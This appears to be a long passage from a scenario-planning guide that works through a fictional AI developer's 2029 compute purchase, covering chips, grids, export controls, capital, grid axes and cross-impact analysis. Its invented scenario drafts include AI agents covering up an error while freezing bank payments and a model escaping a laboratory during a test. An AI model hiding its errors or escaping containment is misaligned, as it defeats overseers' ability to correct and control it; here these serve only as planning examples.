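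Grid connections are among the slowest of those bottlenecks, taking five to ten years in many places. Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than local grids can support at peak demand, and the IEA expects developers will not build them all. Some American developers are building their own gas-fired power stations instead. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas could power data centres by 2030, but a reliable supply requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, and gas turbines are scarce.

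Analysts disagree about how much local opposition will add to the delays. TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, reports that suppliers generally expect delays to American data centres after November's midterm elections, starting in 2028 or possibly late 2027. It expects stricter state rules and slower spending to cut growth in AI server shipments to about 10% in 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *研調：美國晶片管制、資料中心建置變數 AI 供應鏈成長動能承壓*. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) argues that observers exaggerate the effect of local moratoriums. Its publisher, SemiAnalysis, sells data on the sites it tracks, so it knows them well but also has a commercial interest in the boom. For a single buyer, the location of its supplier's site probably matters more than the national total.

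### Export controls and regulation

Policy can quickly change the supply of advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that provides significant computing power to companies based in China. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American buyers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the control can apply to chips already installed if the data centre later changes whom it serves.

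The effect depends on the buyer. A non-American developer renting in Malaysia may face months of delay. An American developer could find chips slightly easier to get, because Nvidia can redirect them while demand exceeds supply. DIGITIMES, another Taiwanese research firm, nevertheless cut its forecast of Nvidia's 2027 shipments by 500,000 chips, according to 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* (2026). Public comments on the rule close on 19 January 2027, almost three weeks after the board's deadline, so the board must choose before it knows the final wording.

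### Efficiency, capability and adoption

The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. At that rate, it would fall another thousandfold in three years, and a developer still selling today's tasks in 2029 would need almost no capacity. But users have moved on to more demanding tasks, such as generating video or having AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer.

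Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If every task needed a tenth of the energy it had needed a year earlier, these data centres did about 15 times as much work. This estimate is rough because some of the electricity was used to train models. Still, use has grown faster than efficiency so far.

A small change in the balance between efficiency and use could decide the board's question. The difference between needing 2 GW and 6 GW in 2029 is a factor of three, or about 44% a year for three years. When efficiency and use are both changing roughly tenfold a year, nobody can estimate the gap between them that precisely.

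Demand also depends on how capable the systems become and how quickly customers adopt them. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three questions on which experts disagree: whether current methods can reach AGI, how fast the economy would adopt it, and how fast systems would improve after that. Adoption speed matters most to a compute buyer because adoption brings in the revenue. Major providers reported that active users tripled and revenue grew fivefold over the past year. But growth from a small base is weak evidence about demand in 2029, and Anthropic misjudged its own sales by a wide margin within months.

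Rapid progress in the laboratory combined with slow adoption would be especially awkward for the developer. It would want far more compute for research because its rivals' systems were improving quickly, but it would have little extra revenue to pay for it.

### Capital and the limits to compute growth

The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the IEA expected this to rise by 75% in 2026. Companies can no longer fund data centres on this scale from their own cash, so construction depends on how much lenders and shareholders think AI will earn. TrendForce expects the nine largest cloud companies to spend about $1.46 trillion in 2027, up about 55%, and $1.67 trillion in 2028, up only 14%. It also reports that lenders have become more cautious about data centres that don't have a large cloud company as a customer. A mid-sized developer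 should therefore ask whether its supplier can fund new data centres.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains why the leading developers can't keep growing as fast as they have. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold, so OpenAI was growing partly by taking a larger share. If the two companies start at 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, their share reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five.

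After that they can grow only as fast as the world's supply. Epoch AI calculates that growing fourfold a year would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, even with better chips. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to rise to more than $4 trillion in 2029, or nearly 4% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks that is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. TrendForce's figures, which cover fewer companies, suggest that spending will grow much more slowly.

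Epoch AI calls its estimates of each developer's compute tentative, and it does not predict that compute growth will stop suddenly. Even if spending stayed flat, companies would still add chips every year, and the chips would keep improving. For the developer in the example, the more immediate danger is that OpenAI and Anthropic take most of the new supply and leave smaller buyers to compete for the rest. A slowdown at those two companies would ease that competition.

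### Whether developers can control advanced systems

Loss of control means AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. One of the Centre for Future Generations' nine parameters is a method for keeping AI systems to their developer's goals even when people can no longer judge the systems' work accurately. Without such a method, a developer might have to withhold its strongest model under its own safety policy, or governments might restrict all models above some level of capability. Either could leave much of the 6 GW idle.

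Evidence about this force is hard to quantify. Corin Katzke, writing for the AI governance group Convergence Analysis, describes a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters debated existential risks for months without converging on the questions about AI. Katzke also notes that Anthropic plans for optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios about how hard AI safety will be.

### What is already fixed

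Some of what will happen has already been decided, just as rain on the upper Ganges decides a later flood downstream. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count more than 24 GW of data centres in an advanced stage of construction, all due in 2027. They forecast 43 GW of additions that year, while the investor Brad Gerstner expects about 25 GW. Gerstner's figure looks low, because the 24 GW count covers only 40 of the several hundred sites at that stage. Both forecasts include roughly the first 25 GW, so a planner can put that much into every scenario.

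A planner can also treat the 2027 memory shortage and the steady improvement of chips as predetermined. Chips have historically delivered about 30% more computing per dollar each year. Many large contracts run past 2029, so much of the capacity they cover will probably exist whether or not customers want it. This makes weak demand more dangerous for the board, because other developers would also have spare capacity to sublet.

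Most of these certainties end before 2029. The IEA estimates that a data centre takes two to three years to build, so by the end of 2027 companies will have started most of the sites that can serve customers in 2029. Supply will therefore become clearer a year or more before demand does. That is useful if the developer has an option to expand and can wait before giving notice.

### Scoring the forces

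To rank the forces, the planners score each one from 1 to 5 for effect and for uncertainty. The example's three options range from 2 GW to 6 GW, a difference of 4 GW. A force scores 1 for effect if it could change the use of almost none of that 4 GW, and 5 if it could by itself determine the use of all of it. It scores 1 for uncertainty if credible sources nearly agree about its course to 2029, and 5 if they disagree so widely that a middle estimate is useless. The table gives illustrative scores from two people at the developer.

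| Force | Finance director: effect | Finance director: uncertainty | Head of research: effect | Head of research: uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and adoption | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Capital markets | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Chip supply | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Electricity and grid connection | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Export controls and regulation | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
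| Local opposition | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Control of advanced systems | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Multiplying the two scores would be a mistake, because a force with 5 for effect and 1 for uncertainty would get the same product as one with 1 for effect and 5 for uncertainty. The first is a predetermined element that belongs in every scenario, while the second can be left out.

The planners can check their uncertainty scores against the ratings that Sarma and colleagues at RAND give to common signals about AI. The RAND team trusts trends in compute and investment more than any AGI date, and rates the continuation of scaling trends as medium and forecasts of economic impact as low. By these ratings, the developer has its best evidence on supply and its worst on demand, the force that affects the decision most.

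Both scorers put capability and adoption at or near the top, and their small differences elsewhere hardly matter. They disagree sharply about control, which one scores 2 and the other 5. It is better to ask each of them what event they have in mind and how many gigawatts it would idle than to average their scores to 3.5, which neither believes. The finance director may be thinking of a safety problem that delays one product by three months. The head of research may be thinking of a serious incident in 2028, after which governments halt the most capable models throughout 2029.

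Once they have described these events, they may find that they meant different things by "control", which a clearer definition will settle. If they disagree about a fact, such as what the company's safety policy would require, someone can look it up. If they still disagree about how likely a long halt is, the planners should keep the force for the next step. Keeping an extra force takes them an afternoon's work, whereas one they drop now will probably never reach the board. A low effect score means only that a force has little bearing on this purchase. Loss of control could matter enormously to everyone else without changing which contract is best.

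### When the planner can move the forces

The procedure assumes that driving forces lie outside the planner's control, but a large developer or a government can control some of them. In his post for Convergence Analysis, Katzke points out that "a rigid parameter for one actor might be a lever for another". The November export rule is a driving force for every AI developer, but the US Department of Commerce wrote it. A small company has to accept the local grid as it is, but according to IBTimes UK, Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need and to bring new power generation online.

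Large buyers also change the market they are trying to predict. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of this year's tight supply and of a roughly 30% rise in the hourly price of AI chips. Google has reserved so much manufacturing capacity in Taiwan through its chip partners that its rivals have found it harder to get their own. The developer in the example is smaller, but on the IEA's figures its extra 4 GW would still be more than a tenth of the about 30 GW that the world will add in an average year to 2030.

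Forecasts can have a similar effect. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about how fast chips were improving. The semiconductor industry then built its shared plans around it, and companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up. Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Optimistic forecasts of AGI can attract money and talent, which speeds up development, while pessimistic ones can slow it or make people complacent.

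This weakens some of the evidence in the ranking. Capital investment is one of RAND's most robust signals, but that rating reflects how consistent and independent the signal is, not how accurately it predicts dates. If investors are spending because they have read that AGI is near, their spending doesn't independently confirm the forecast. Likewise, a developer that announces a huge data centre should not count rivals' matching announcements as new evidence of demand.

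Planners can test a force by asking whether it would take a different course if the board chose a different option. If it would, they should move the part that depends on the choice out of the scenarios and attach it to the option. In the example, option B commits the developer to 6 GW, and rivals might respond by building more. If customers use all 6 GW, option B makes a profit of $60 billion and option C, which reserves 4 GW of the total, makes $48 billion. But if rivals' extra capacity cuts the price of AI work by 10%, option B's profit also falls to $48 billion. Planners who left out the rivals' response would miss that C does just as well, assuming that rivals would react less to a quiet reservation than to a firm order.

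Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. 聯合新聞網 reports that TrendForce expects the November rule to push Chinese cloud companies towards domestic chips. TrendForce forecasts that the four largest will increase shipments of chips they design themselves by more than 66% in 2027. An American official who treated China's chip supply as fixed would therefore overestimate the rule's effect.

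Rivals don't always respond by building. A large order could persuade a weaker competitor to give up, or a competitor might have been planning to expand anyway. Planners can write two or three plausible responses beside each option and check whether they would still make the same choice under each one. If they wouldn't, and nobody can say which response is likely, they should add rivals' behaviour to the table and score it like any other force.

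## Choosing the axes and the set of scenarios

The planners have now scored eight forces. Even if each force could turn out in only two ways, they would combine into 256 futures, more than any board will read. In step five of Schwartz's procedure, planners usually cut the number to four by crossing two axes to make a grid.

### Crossing two uncertainties

Wright and Cairns published an eight-stage version of the method in 2011, which *N-Factorial Scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024) treats as the standard. Planners first group related forces into clusters, then rank and cross the clusters instead of single forces. Grouping first helps because several modest forces may push a decision the same way.

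In the example, the planners grouped capability, adoption and algorithmic efficiency into a cluster called "growth in paid demand". They grouped export controls, other regulation and problems with controlling advanced systems into a second cluster called "limits on training and deploying advanced AI". The finance director and the head of research disagreed about how strongly control problems could affect the purchase. But a safety incident, a new law and the company's own safety policy could each idle the same data centres, so the second cluster as a whole matters to both of them.

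Capital markets also scored well, but they depend too heavily on AI sales to be a good second axis alongside demand. Chip supply, electricity and local opposition aren't axes either, but they are part of every scenario.

The ends of each axis need definitions that someone could check in 2029. Demand means the capacity that customers' work would fill if the developer could sell its strongest models freely. Without that condition, a ban on those models would also lower demand, and the two axes would partly measure the same thing. Growth is fast if demand is 8 GW and slow if it is 3 GW. Limits are tight if law or safety policy stops the developer from training or selling its strongest models for most of 2029, and light if neither restricts either activity.

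| Scenario | Growth in paid demand | Limits on advanced AI | Usable capacity in 2029 | Most profitable option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fast | light | 8 GW | B (6 GW firm) |
| 2 | fast | tight | 4 GW | C (2 GW firm, 4 GW reserved) |
| 3 | slow | light | 3 GW | C |
| 4 | slow | tight | 1 GW | A (2 GW firm) |

The capacities are illustrative. They run from below the smallest contract to above the largest, so that either contract could turn out to be the wrong size. Tight limits halve usable capacity when demand is strong and cut it by two-thirds when demand is weak. The planners assume that customers will accept older models when AI is scarce, but can get them cheaply elsewhere when demand is weak.

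### Three tests for an axis

Planners should check that both ends of each axis are plausible, that moving along the axis changes which option is best, and that neither axis largely determines the other.

In AI, judgements about what is plausible can go out of date within months. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) considered it plausible that progress would stall completely, leaving AI in 2030 roughly where it stood in October 2025. Four months after that paper appeared, the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) put even its lowest level of capability well above that of existing systems. Progress during 2026, including OpenAI's solution of a Millennium Prize problem, has since ruled out the OECD paper's stall scenario. Progress could still stop from here, but demand could grow slowly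 even if it doesn't, because customers can be slow to pay for systems that already work. Tight limits would go much further than the American chip rule of November 2026, but a serious accident with an advanced system could plausibly lead to them.

To test whether an axis affects the decision, the planners need to know where the best option changes. Suppose the developer can use between 2 GW and 6 GW in 2029. Option A earns a flat $20 billion. Option C earns $8 billion for each gigawatt used, and option B earns $20 billion for each gigawatt, minus $60 billion. Setting the earnings equal in pairs shows that A is the most profitable below 2.5 GW, C between 2.5 GW and 5 GW, and B above 5 GW.

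An axis passes the test if moving along it takes usable capacity across 2.5 GW or 5 GW, and both of the developer's axes do. With fast growth, tighter limits change the best option from B to C. With slow growth, they change it from C to A. Planners can also use these thresholds to decide how far to extend an axis. The best option is the same whether scenario 1 allows 8 GW or 20 GW, and an axis running from 6 GW to 20 GW would fail the test despite its wide range.

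Axes from general guides often fail this test too. *Creative approach 2x2 scenarios*, a guide from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), crosses the pace of technology adoption with social cohesion. This puts an inclusive digital society and a divided, stagnant one in opposite corners. A ministry planning digital public services could use both axes. A compute buyer could use the first, but would have trouble working out how social cohesion affects the number of gigawatts it needs.

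Independence is the hardest of the three to judge. *How to build foresight scenarios* (2006) describes the aim as "two orthogonal axes", but drawing the axes at right angles doesn't make the forces independent. Wright and Cairns, quoted by Roth and colleagues, offer a simple check. If the team finds any of the four cells implausible, the two factors are not independent, and the team should merge them and use another factor for the second axis.

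That check detects only the strongest links between the axes. Fast growth could lead to tight limits because wider use of AI brings more accidents, job losses and political attention. Suppose the planners think fast and slow growth are equally likely, and expect tight limits 80% of the time if growth is fast but only 20% of the time if it is slow. Fast growth with tight limits then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, as does slow growth with light limits. The other two combinations have a probability of 10% each. If the axes were independent and each end equally likely, every cell would have 25%. No cell is implausible, so the axes pass Wright and Cairns's check, but scenarios 2 and 3 together hold 80% of the probability.

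Planners can safely drop an unlikely scenario only if its consequences are also unremarkable, so the board should keep the other two. Option C is the most profitable in both of the likely scenarios, and a board that saw only those would conclude that C always wins. Fast growth with light limits is the main reason to sign the large contract. The main reason not to sign is that, under slow growth with tight limits, option B would leave the company paying for five idle gigawatts. The board should consider a one-in-ten chance of that, especially when the 80% behind it is a guess.

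A stronger link would change the advice. If tight limits followed fast growth 95% of the time and slow growth 5% of the time, scenarios 1 and 4 would each have only a 2.5% chance. The planners would then probably learn more by merging demand and limits into one axis and testing another force, such as chip supply, as the second.

### Starting from more than two uncertainties

Planners who want to keep more than two factors often use general morphological analysis. They list the possible states of each factor and check whether each pair of states could both be true in the same future. They then rule out every combination that contains an impossible pair.

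In the example, the planners might add a third factor to demand and limits, capital for data centres, which could be plentiful or scarce. Three factors with two states each give eight combinations. The planners might decide that slow demand and plentiful capital can't last together until 2029, because lenders would not keep paying for data centres that nobody used. This removes two combinations and leaves six. All four of the grid's scenarios remain possible, and capital adds little when demand is slow.

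Checking pairs saves far more work when there are many factors. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) uses 14 factors with three or four states each. These allow about 15 million combinations of states but fewer than 1,000 pairs. The table compares its set with four others.

| Published set | Starting factors | Possible combinations | Final set |
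|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, original set | 5 axes with two ends each | 32 | 5 scenarios, from 13 coherent combinations |
| Government Office for Science, June 2026 | 6 five-point scales | 15,625 | 5 scenarios |
| Centre for Future Generations, 2025 | 9 yes-or-no parameters | 512 | 5 scenarios with two endings each |
| Kilian and colleagues | 14 factors with 46 states in all | 15,116,544 | 4 scenarios |
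| Hobbs and colleagues, for the OECD | 1 scale of AI progress | 4 levels | 4 scenarios with eight variations |

The British team developed its original set in 2023 with more than 70 experts. It tested each end of its five axes against every other end, which cut the 32 possible combinations to 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the update, the team made job losses a separate uncertainty from adoption, bringing the total to six, and rated every scenario from 1 to 5 on each. "Slow Burn", for example, scores 1 for capability and adoption but 4 for security.

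The British scenarios leave out anything the UK government might do, so that officials can test their own policies against them. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, this made all the original scenarios difficult. The update added a more hopeful one, "Augmented Growth", for balance. It also generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, although the team concedes that capability and adoption might not rise together. A compute buyer should add a scenario with rapid progress and slow adoption, because that combination is especially awkward for a developer.

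The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) started with nine yes-or-no parameters, such as whether AI can automate AI research, when it developed the five scenarios in its 2025 set, *The future of AI*. The team removed combinations that it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, sorted the rest into about ten groups, then revised them after comments from outside experts. *The future of AI* presents the scenarios on two axes, whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised or decentralised, but CFG used these axes to help readers compare the scenarios, not to generate them.

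CFG lists four of its exclusions, so outsiders can check them. Together, they leave 210 of the 512 combinations, which the team then narrowed down mostly by judgement. One exclusion rules out an arms race between the United States and China unless AI can already automate AI research, which is debatable because governments may race towards a capability that they only expect. Another rules out the combination of powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more to policymakers. A future that is missing from the set may therefore still be quite likely. CFG also defines a narrow American lead over China inconsistently, as less than a year in the list of parameters but as at least a year in the explanation of one exclusion.

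Kilian and colleagues reduced 15 million combinations of states to four scenarios, but they didn't test each full combination. They surveyed experts on the impact and likelihood of each state, and received 42 answers on impact and 79 on likelihood. They then averaged the scores for pairs of states and sorted the pairs into four groups with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar numbers. States ended up in the same scenario because experts gave them similar scores, which doesn't show that they would occur together. The user of k-means also chooses the number of groups, so the number four was not a result of the analysis.

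Some of the paper's counts are also inconsistent. The text gives 47 states, but the results list 46, which is the number that produces the 15,116,544 combinations. The paper reports 1,120 pairs after removing redundant and inconsistent ones, but 46 states allow only 981 pairs from different factors, so the total probably counts some pairs twice. In any case, three of the four scenarios put advanced AI after 2042, so they are of little use to someone buying compute for 2029.

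Hobbs and colleagues varied only the pace of progress. In their scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They combined published research, expert interviews and extrapolated trends, and scored each scenario on nine abilities, from language to robotics. In variations such as "Digital Only AI", some abilities advance without others. The pace of progress is a good starting point for thinking about capability, but the developer could not build its whole set of scenarios from it. Scenarios 1 and 2 could have equally capable AI and still differ by 4 GW, because in one of them the company can't freely train or sell its best models.

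CFG, the OECD team and the British update all decline to estimate how likely their scenarios are. The Government Office for Science adds that its scenarios overlap and that the real future will mix elements of several. Overlapping scenarios without probabilities suit an exercise meant to broaden officials' thinking. But a board that wants to weigh a 10% risk against a 40% one needs scenarios that don't overlap, and must estimate the probabilities itself.

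### Cross-impact balances

A pairwise check shows which states can occur together, but it misses cases where one state makes another unlikely without ruling it out. Planners can account for these influences with cross-impact balances, a method Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed in 2001. They score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to +3. To test a scenario, they add up the scores from its states for each possible state of every factor. The scenario is consistent if, for every factor, no other state has a higher total than the one in the scenario.

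Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, writes the rule as an inequality:

Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

Here zᵢ is the state that the scenario gives to factor i, and Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is that state's influence on state l of factor j. The inequality must hold for every factor j and every state l that j could take, and it still holds if the two sides are equal.

His own example has five people who influence one another's opinions. Each can agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent, which gives 243 combinations, but only two are consistent. In one, everybody is indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Tom and Ray always end up with the same opinion, although neither influences the other directly. People easily miss indirect effects like this when they look at one pair at a time.

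The table gives illustrative scores for the developer. Each row shows how one state affects the two states of the other factors.

| If this is true | Demand: fast / slow | Limits: light / tight | Capital: plentiful / scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand is fast | – | −2 / +2 | +3 / −3 |
| Demand is slow | – | +2 / −2 | −3 / +3 |
| Limits are light | 0 / 0 | – | +1 / −1 |
| Limits are tight | 0 / 0 | – | −1 / +1 |
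| Capital is plentiful | +1 / −1 | 0 / 0 | – |
| Capital is scarce | −1 / +1 | 0 / 0 | – |

To test scenario 1 with plentiful capital, the planners add up the rows for fast demand, light limits and plentiful capital. Fast demand scores +1 against −1 for slow demand, and plentiful capital scores +4 against −4 for scarce capital, so both pass. But light limits score −2 against +2 for tight limits, so the scenario is inconsistent. Scenario 2 with plentiful capital is consistent, because tight limits (+2), plentiful capital (+2) and fast demand (+1) all score higher than their alternatives.

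Only two of the eight combinations are consistent: scenario 2 with plentiful capital and scenario 3 with scarce capital. Scenarios 2 and 3 each had a 40% chance in the earlier calculation. Both methods start from the assumption that fast growth provokes tight limits, so their agreement is not independent evidence. If the planners scored growth as having no effect on limits, all four of the grid's scenarios would pass the consistency check.

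The result also shows the danger of discarding inconsistent scenarios. A board that received only the two consistent scenarios would again see option C win in both. "Inconsistent" here means that the other forces push against a state, but an outside event could still produce it. For example, a government might keep limits light despite a public backlash because it feared falling behind a rival country.

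Planners can also learn from how an inconsistent scenario would change. They switch each failing state to the one with the highest score, recalculate, and repeat until nothing changes or the scenarios start to cycle. Scenario 1 then turns into scenario 2, and scenario 4 into scenario 3. Fast growth with light limits may therefore be a temporary phase, in which sales grow before the rules tighten. But the developer's decision covers only 2029, and if the phase lasted until the end of that year, the large contract would still be the best choice.

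Scoring takes a lot of work. The three factors above needed 24 scores, and the planners' original eight forces, with two states each, would need 224. *Cross-Impact Analysis with Crowdsourcing for Constructing Consistent Scenarios* lists common complaints about cross-impact methods, including the time they take, their dependence on a few experts and the inconsistency of those experts' scores. It proposes collecting judgements from a crowd instead. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) uses simulated experts for an analysis that runs from 2025 to 2050, and adds shocks that disturb the scores. Simulated panels should cut the time needed, but it is less clear whether they improve the judgements, because the AI models on a panel may share the same blind spots.

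### Are two axes enough?

*The Current state of scenario development* (2007) calls the grid a very good technique but complains that consultants and organisations have made it the default for all their scenario work. Ramírez and Wilkinson, in *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method* (2014), found that even planners from the same school interpret the grid in two distinct ways, each with advantages and drawbacks.

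*Practicing the scenario axes technique* (2006) reports a similar problem from two years of observing professional planners at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research. In theory, axes give people with different views a common structure, but the planners treated them variously as a backbone, a scaffold that is removed at the end, or a foundation that stays. A team can therefore agree on its axes and still disagree about whether they should shape the final stories.

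Roth and colleagues object to the axes. The standard procedure keeps a third important factor only as a replacement in case one of the first two fails, so planners never combine all three. The two ends of many axes are also neither exact opposites nor the only possibilities. They cite a published grid that sets proactive public policy against a laissez-faire approach, which leaves out a centrally planned economy. They would turn each end into its own yes-or-no question. Two axes then become four questions with 16 possible combinations, most of which the original grid omits.

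This criticism applies to the developer's second axis. "Tight limits" could mean a ban on training stronger models, a ban on selling them, or both. If the developer, like Anthropic, uses only a minority of its compute to serve customers, a ban on training could leave much of that compute idle while sales of existing models continued. A ban on sales would let research continue but remove the revenue that pays for it. The grid puts these different problems in the same cell, so the planners should at least decide which one each story is about.

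In this simple model, demand and limits affect the choice of contract only through the gigawatts the developer can use, so four points on a line would give the same answer as the grid. The grid is still worth drawing because scenarios 2 and 3 favour the same contract for different reasons. In one, customers are waiting but limits hold the developer back, so it will want its reserved capacity as soon as the limits ease. In the other, customers aren't buying and the limits are already light, so easing them won't help.

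The main argument for two axes is that people can use the result. FoAM warns that participants find it hard to keep more than two dimensions in mind, and suggests several separate grids for anyone with more than three uncertainties. Futuribles' *Scenario Building* lists speed and flexibility among the grid's strengths and notes that planners often use it to test whether a policy is robust. A third axis would also double the number of scenarios from four to eight, so a board comparing three contracts would have 24 results to consider instead of 12. Even the teams that began with hundreds or millions of combinations ended with four or five main scenarios. They differ from users of the grid mainly in how much they examined before reducing the number.

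The choice of method depends mostly on who will use the scenarios and how closely the forces are linked. Two axes suit a team with one decision, a few options and a near deadline, provided that both axes pass the three tests. A government office that writes one set of scenarios for every department can't know which uncertainties each department will care about, so it has good reason to start with five or six uncertainties and use morphological analysis. Cross-impact balances are worth the extra work when the factors strongly affect one another and the planners can get enough of the experts' time. A single scale is enough if one force dominates the decision, or if other teams will add their own factors later.

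The grid is the best starting point for the developer. The planners can then spend an afternoon on a three-factor table like the one above to find which scenarios need a special explanation. They should keep all four scenarios, but they will have to explain in the stories for scenarios 1 and 4 what held back the usual pressure on limits.

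## Writing the scenarios and checking that they hold together

A cell of the grid describes only where the developer ends up. In scenario 2, customers would fill 8 GW in 2029, but tight limits let the developer use only 4 GW. In step six of Schwartz's procedure, planners write an account of how the world gets there from today.

A scenario's path can contradict itself even if its end state makes sense. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) gives an example based on Shell's oil scenarios. An oil cartel can impose an embargo and later split up, but the embargo can't stay in force after the split. Planners who check only which states fit together at one moment can miss an error in the order of events.

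### A model account

The scenario starts from conditions that are true now, including the predetermined elements. It then gives dated events with their causes, and explains what each main actor does and why. It ends by describing the world when the capacity arrives, using the decision's own units, here gigawatts. It leaves out the developer's own contract because the board will test all three contracts against the same scenario.

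Here is a first draft of scenario 2. Every event and figure in it is invented.

> In December 2026 the developer's customers fill 1 GW of capacity, and a memory shortage is holding up production of AI chips. The shortage ends in early 2028. By then AI agents can finish month-long office jobs for less than a contractor charges, so companies buy them in bulk and banks let them move money. In June 2028 agents running on a rival's newest model freeze payments at three banks for two days while covering up an error. Nobody can rule out a repeat, so in October the American and European governments forbid sales of any model that strong without a safety licence. They have so few testers that they issue no licences before 2030. Rival developers keep training, because the first to get a licence will win the waiting customers. Throughout 2029 customers would fill 8 GW if the developer could sell them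 its strongest models. Older models are good enough for half of that work, so customers fill 4 GW.

### Testing it line by line

The draft reads smoothly, but several lines fail when the planners question them.

| Line in the draft | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demand grows from 1 GW to 8 GW | Is that growth believable? | Yes. It is about 2.3-fold a year to mid-2029, and Anthropic's sales grew much faster in 2026. |
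| The memory shortage ends in early 2028 | Can chips and buildings be ready for 2029? | Yes, if builders start most sites by the end of 2027. The accident comes too late to stop them. |
| Agents freeze payments at three banks | Why three at once? | The draft gives no reason. The banks should all rent the same agent from one company. |
| Governments act within four months | Can they move that fast? | The United States can: its chip rule of November 2026 took effect before public comments closed. Europe's ban should start in spring 2029. |
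| Governments forbid sales | Can customers get a strong model another way? | Yes, by downloading a free one. The ban should cover business use as well as sales. |
| Testers issue no licences before 2030 | Why does nobody hire more testers? | The draft gives no reason. |
| Rivals keep training | Who pays for it? | The draft doesn't say. |

The writer invented the shortage of testers because Scenario 2 requires limits that last for most of 2029. But the ban costs this developer alone $80 billion a year in sales, and an industry losing that much would pay for more testers. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* offers two questions that catch such errors: what happens next, and has every actor already done whatever best serves its interests? The planners need an obstacle that money can't quickly remove, such as nobody knowing how to test whether a model this strong will hide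 its errors again.

The same questions rule out a version in which the leading developers agree to hold back. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put two questions to an audience of about a hundred people, about 40% of whom worked at leading AI companies. He asked how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its own AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that the typical answer was a lead of about three months, a third of which the company would give up. A show of hands is weak evidence, but a planner whose scenario includes a year-long voluntary halt should explain why this audience was wrong.

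Who pays for the rivals' training could change the board's choice. The ban cuts the rivals' sales too, but many of them have to pay for their compute whether or not they use it. If investors keep lending, the rivals can use the idle capacity for training. If lending stops, they will sublet it cheaply. The developer could then sign for 2 GW under option A and rent another 2 GW when needed, which would be more profitable than option C if the rent were below $14 billion per GW-year. The planners can keep the line about training if they add that investors expect licences in 2030 and lend against them. They should also tell the board what happens if investors don't lend.

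### Giving every scenario the same detail

A board that reads about frozen bank accounts in one scenario and "adoption proceeds slowly" in another will remember the first. All four scenarios should therefore be about the same length, cover the same actors and contain a similar number of dated events. CFG does this on a larger scale, with year-by-year storylines for each of its scenarios. Slow growth also needs a concrete scene. In scenario 3, for example, a hospital group might cancel its AI contract after a year because its staff still have to check every result.

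Scenarios 1 and 4 still need a cause that breaks the usual link between growth and limits. In scenario 1, Washington could decline to act after a similar accident for fear of falling behind China. Scenario 4 needs an accident that doesn't depend on wide commercial use, such as a model escaping from a developer's laboratory during a test.

### Why a better story can be a worse forecast

For any two events A and B, the probability that both happen can't exceed the probability that B happens:

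P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Two events, A and B, cannot be more probable together than B is alone, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which B happens. People who judge the pair more probable than one of its parts commit the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and asked 142 undergraduates which of two statements about her was more probable. 85% chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller".

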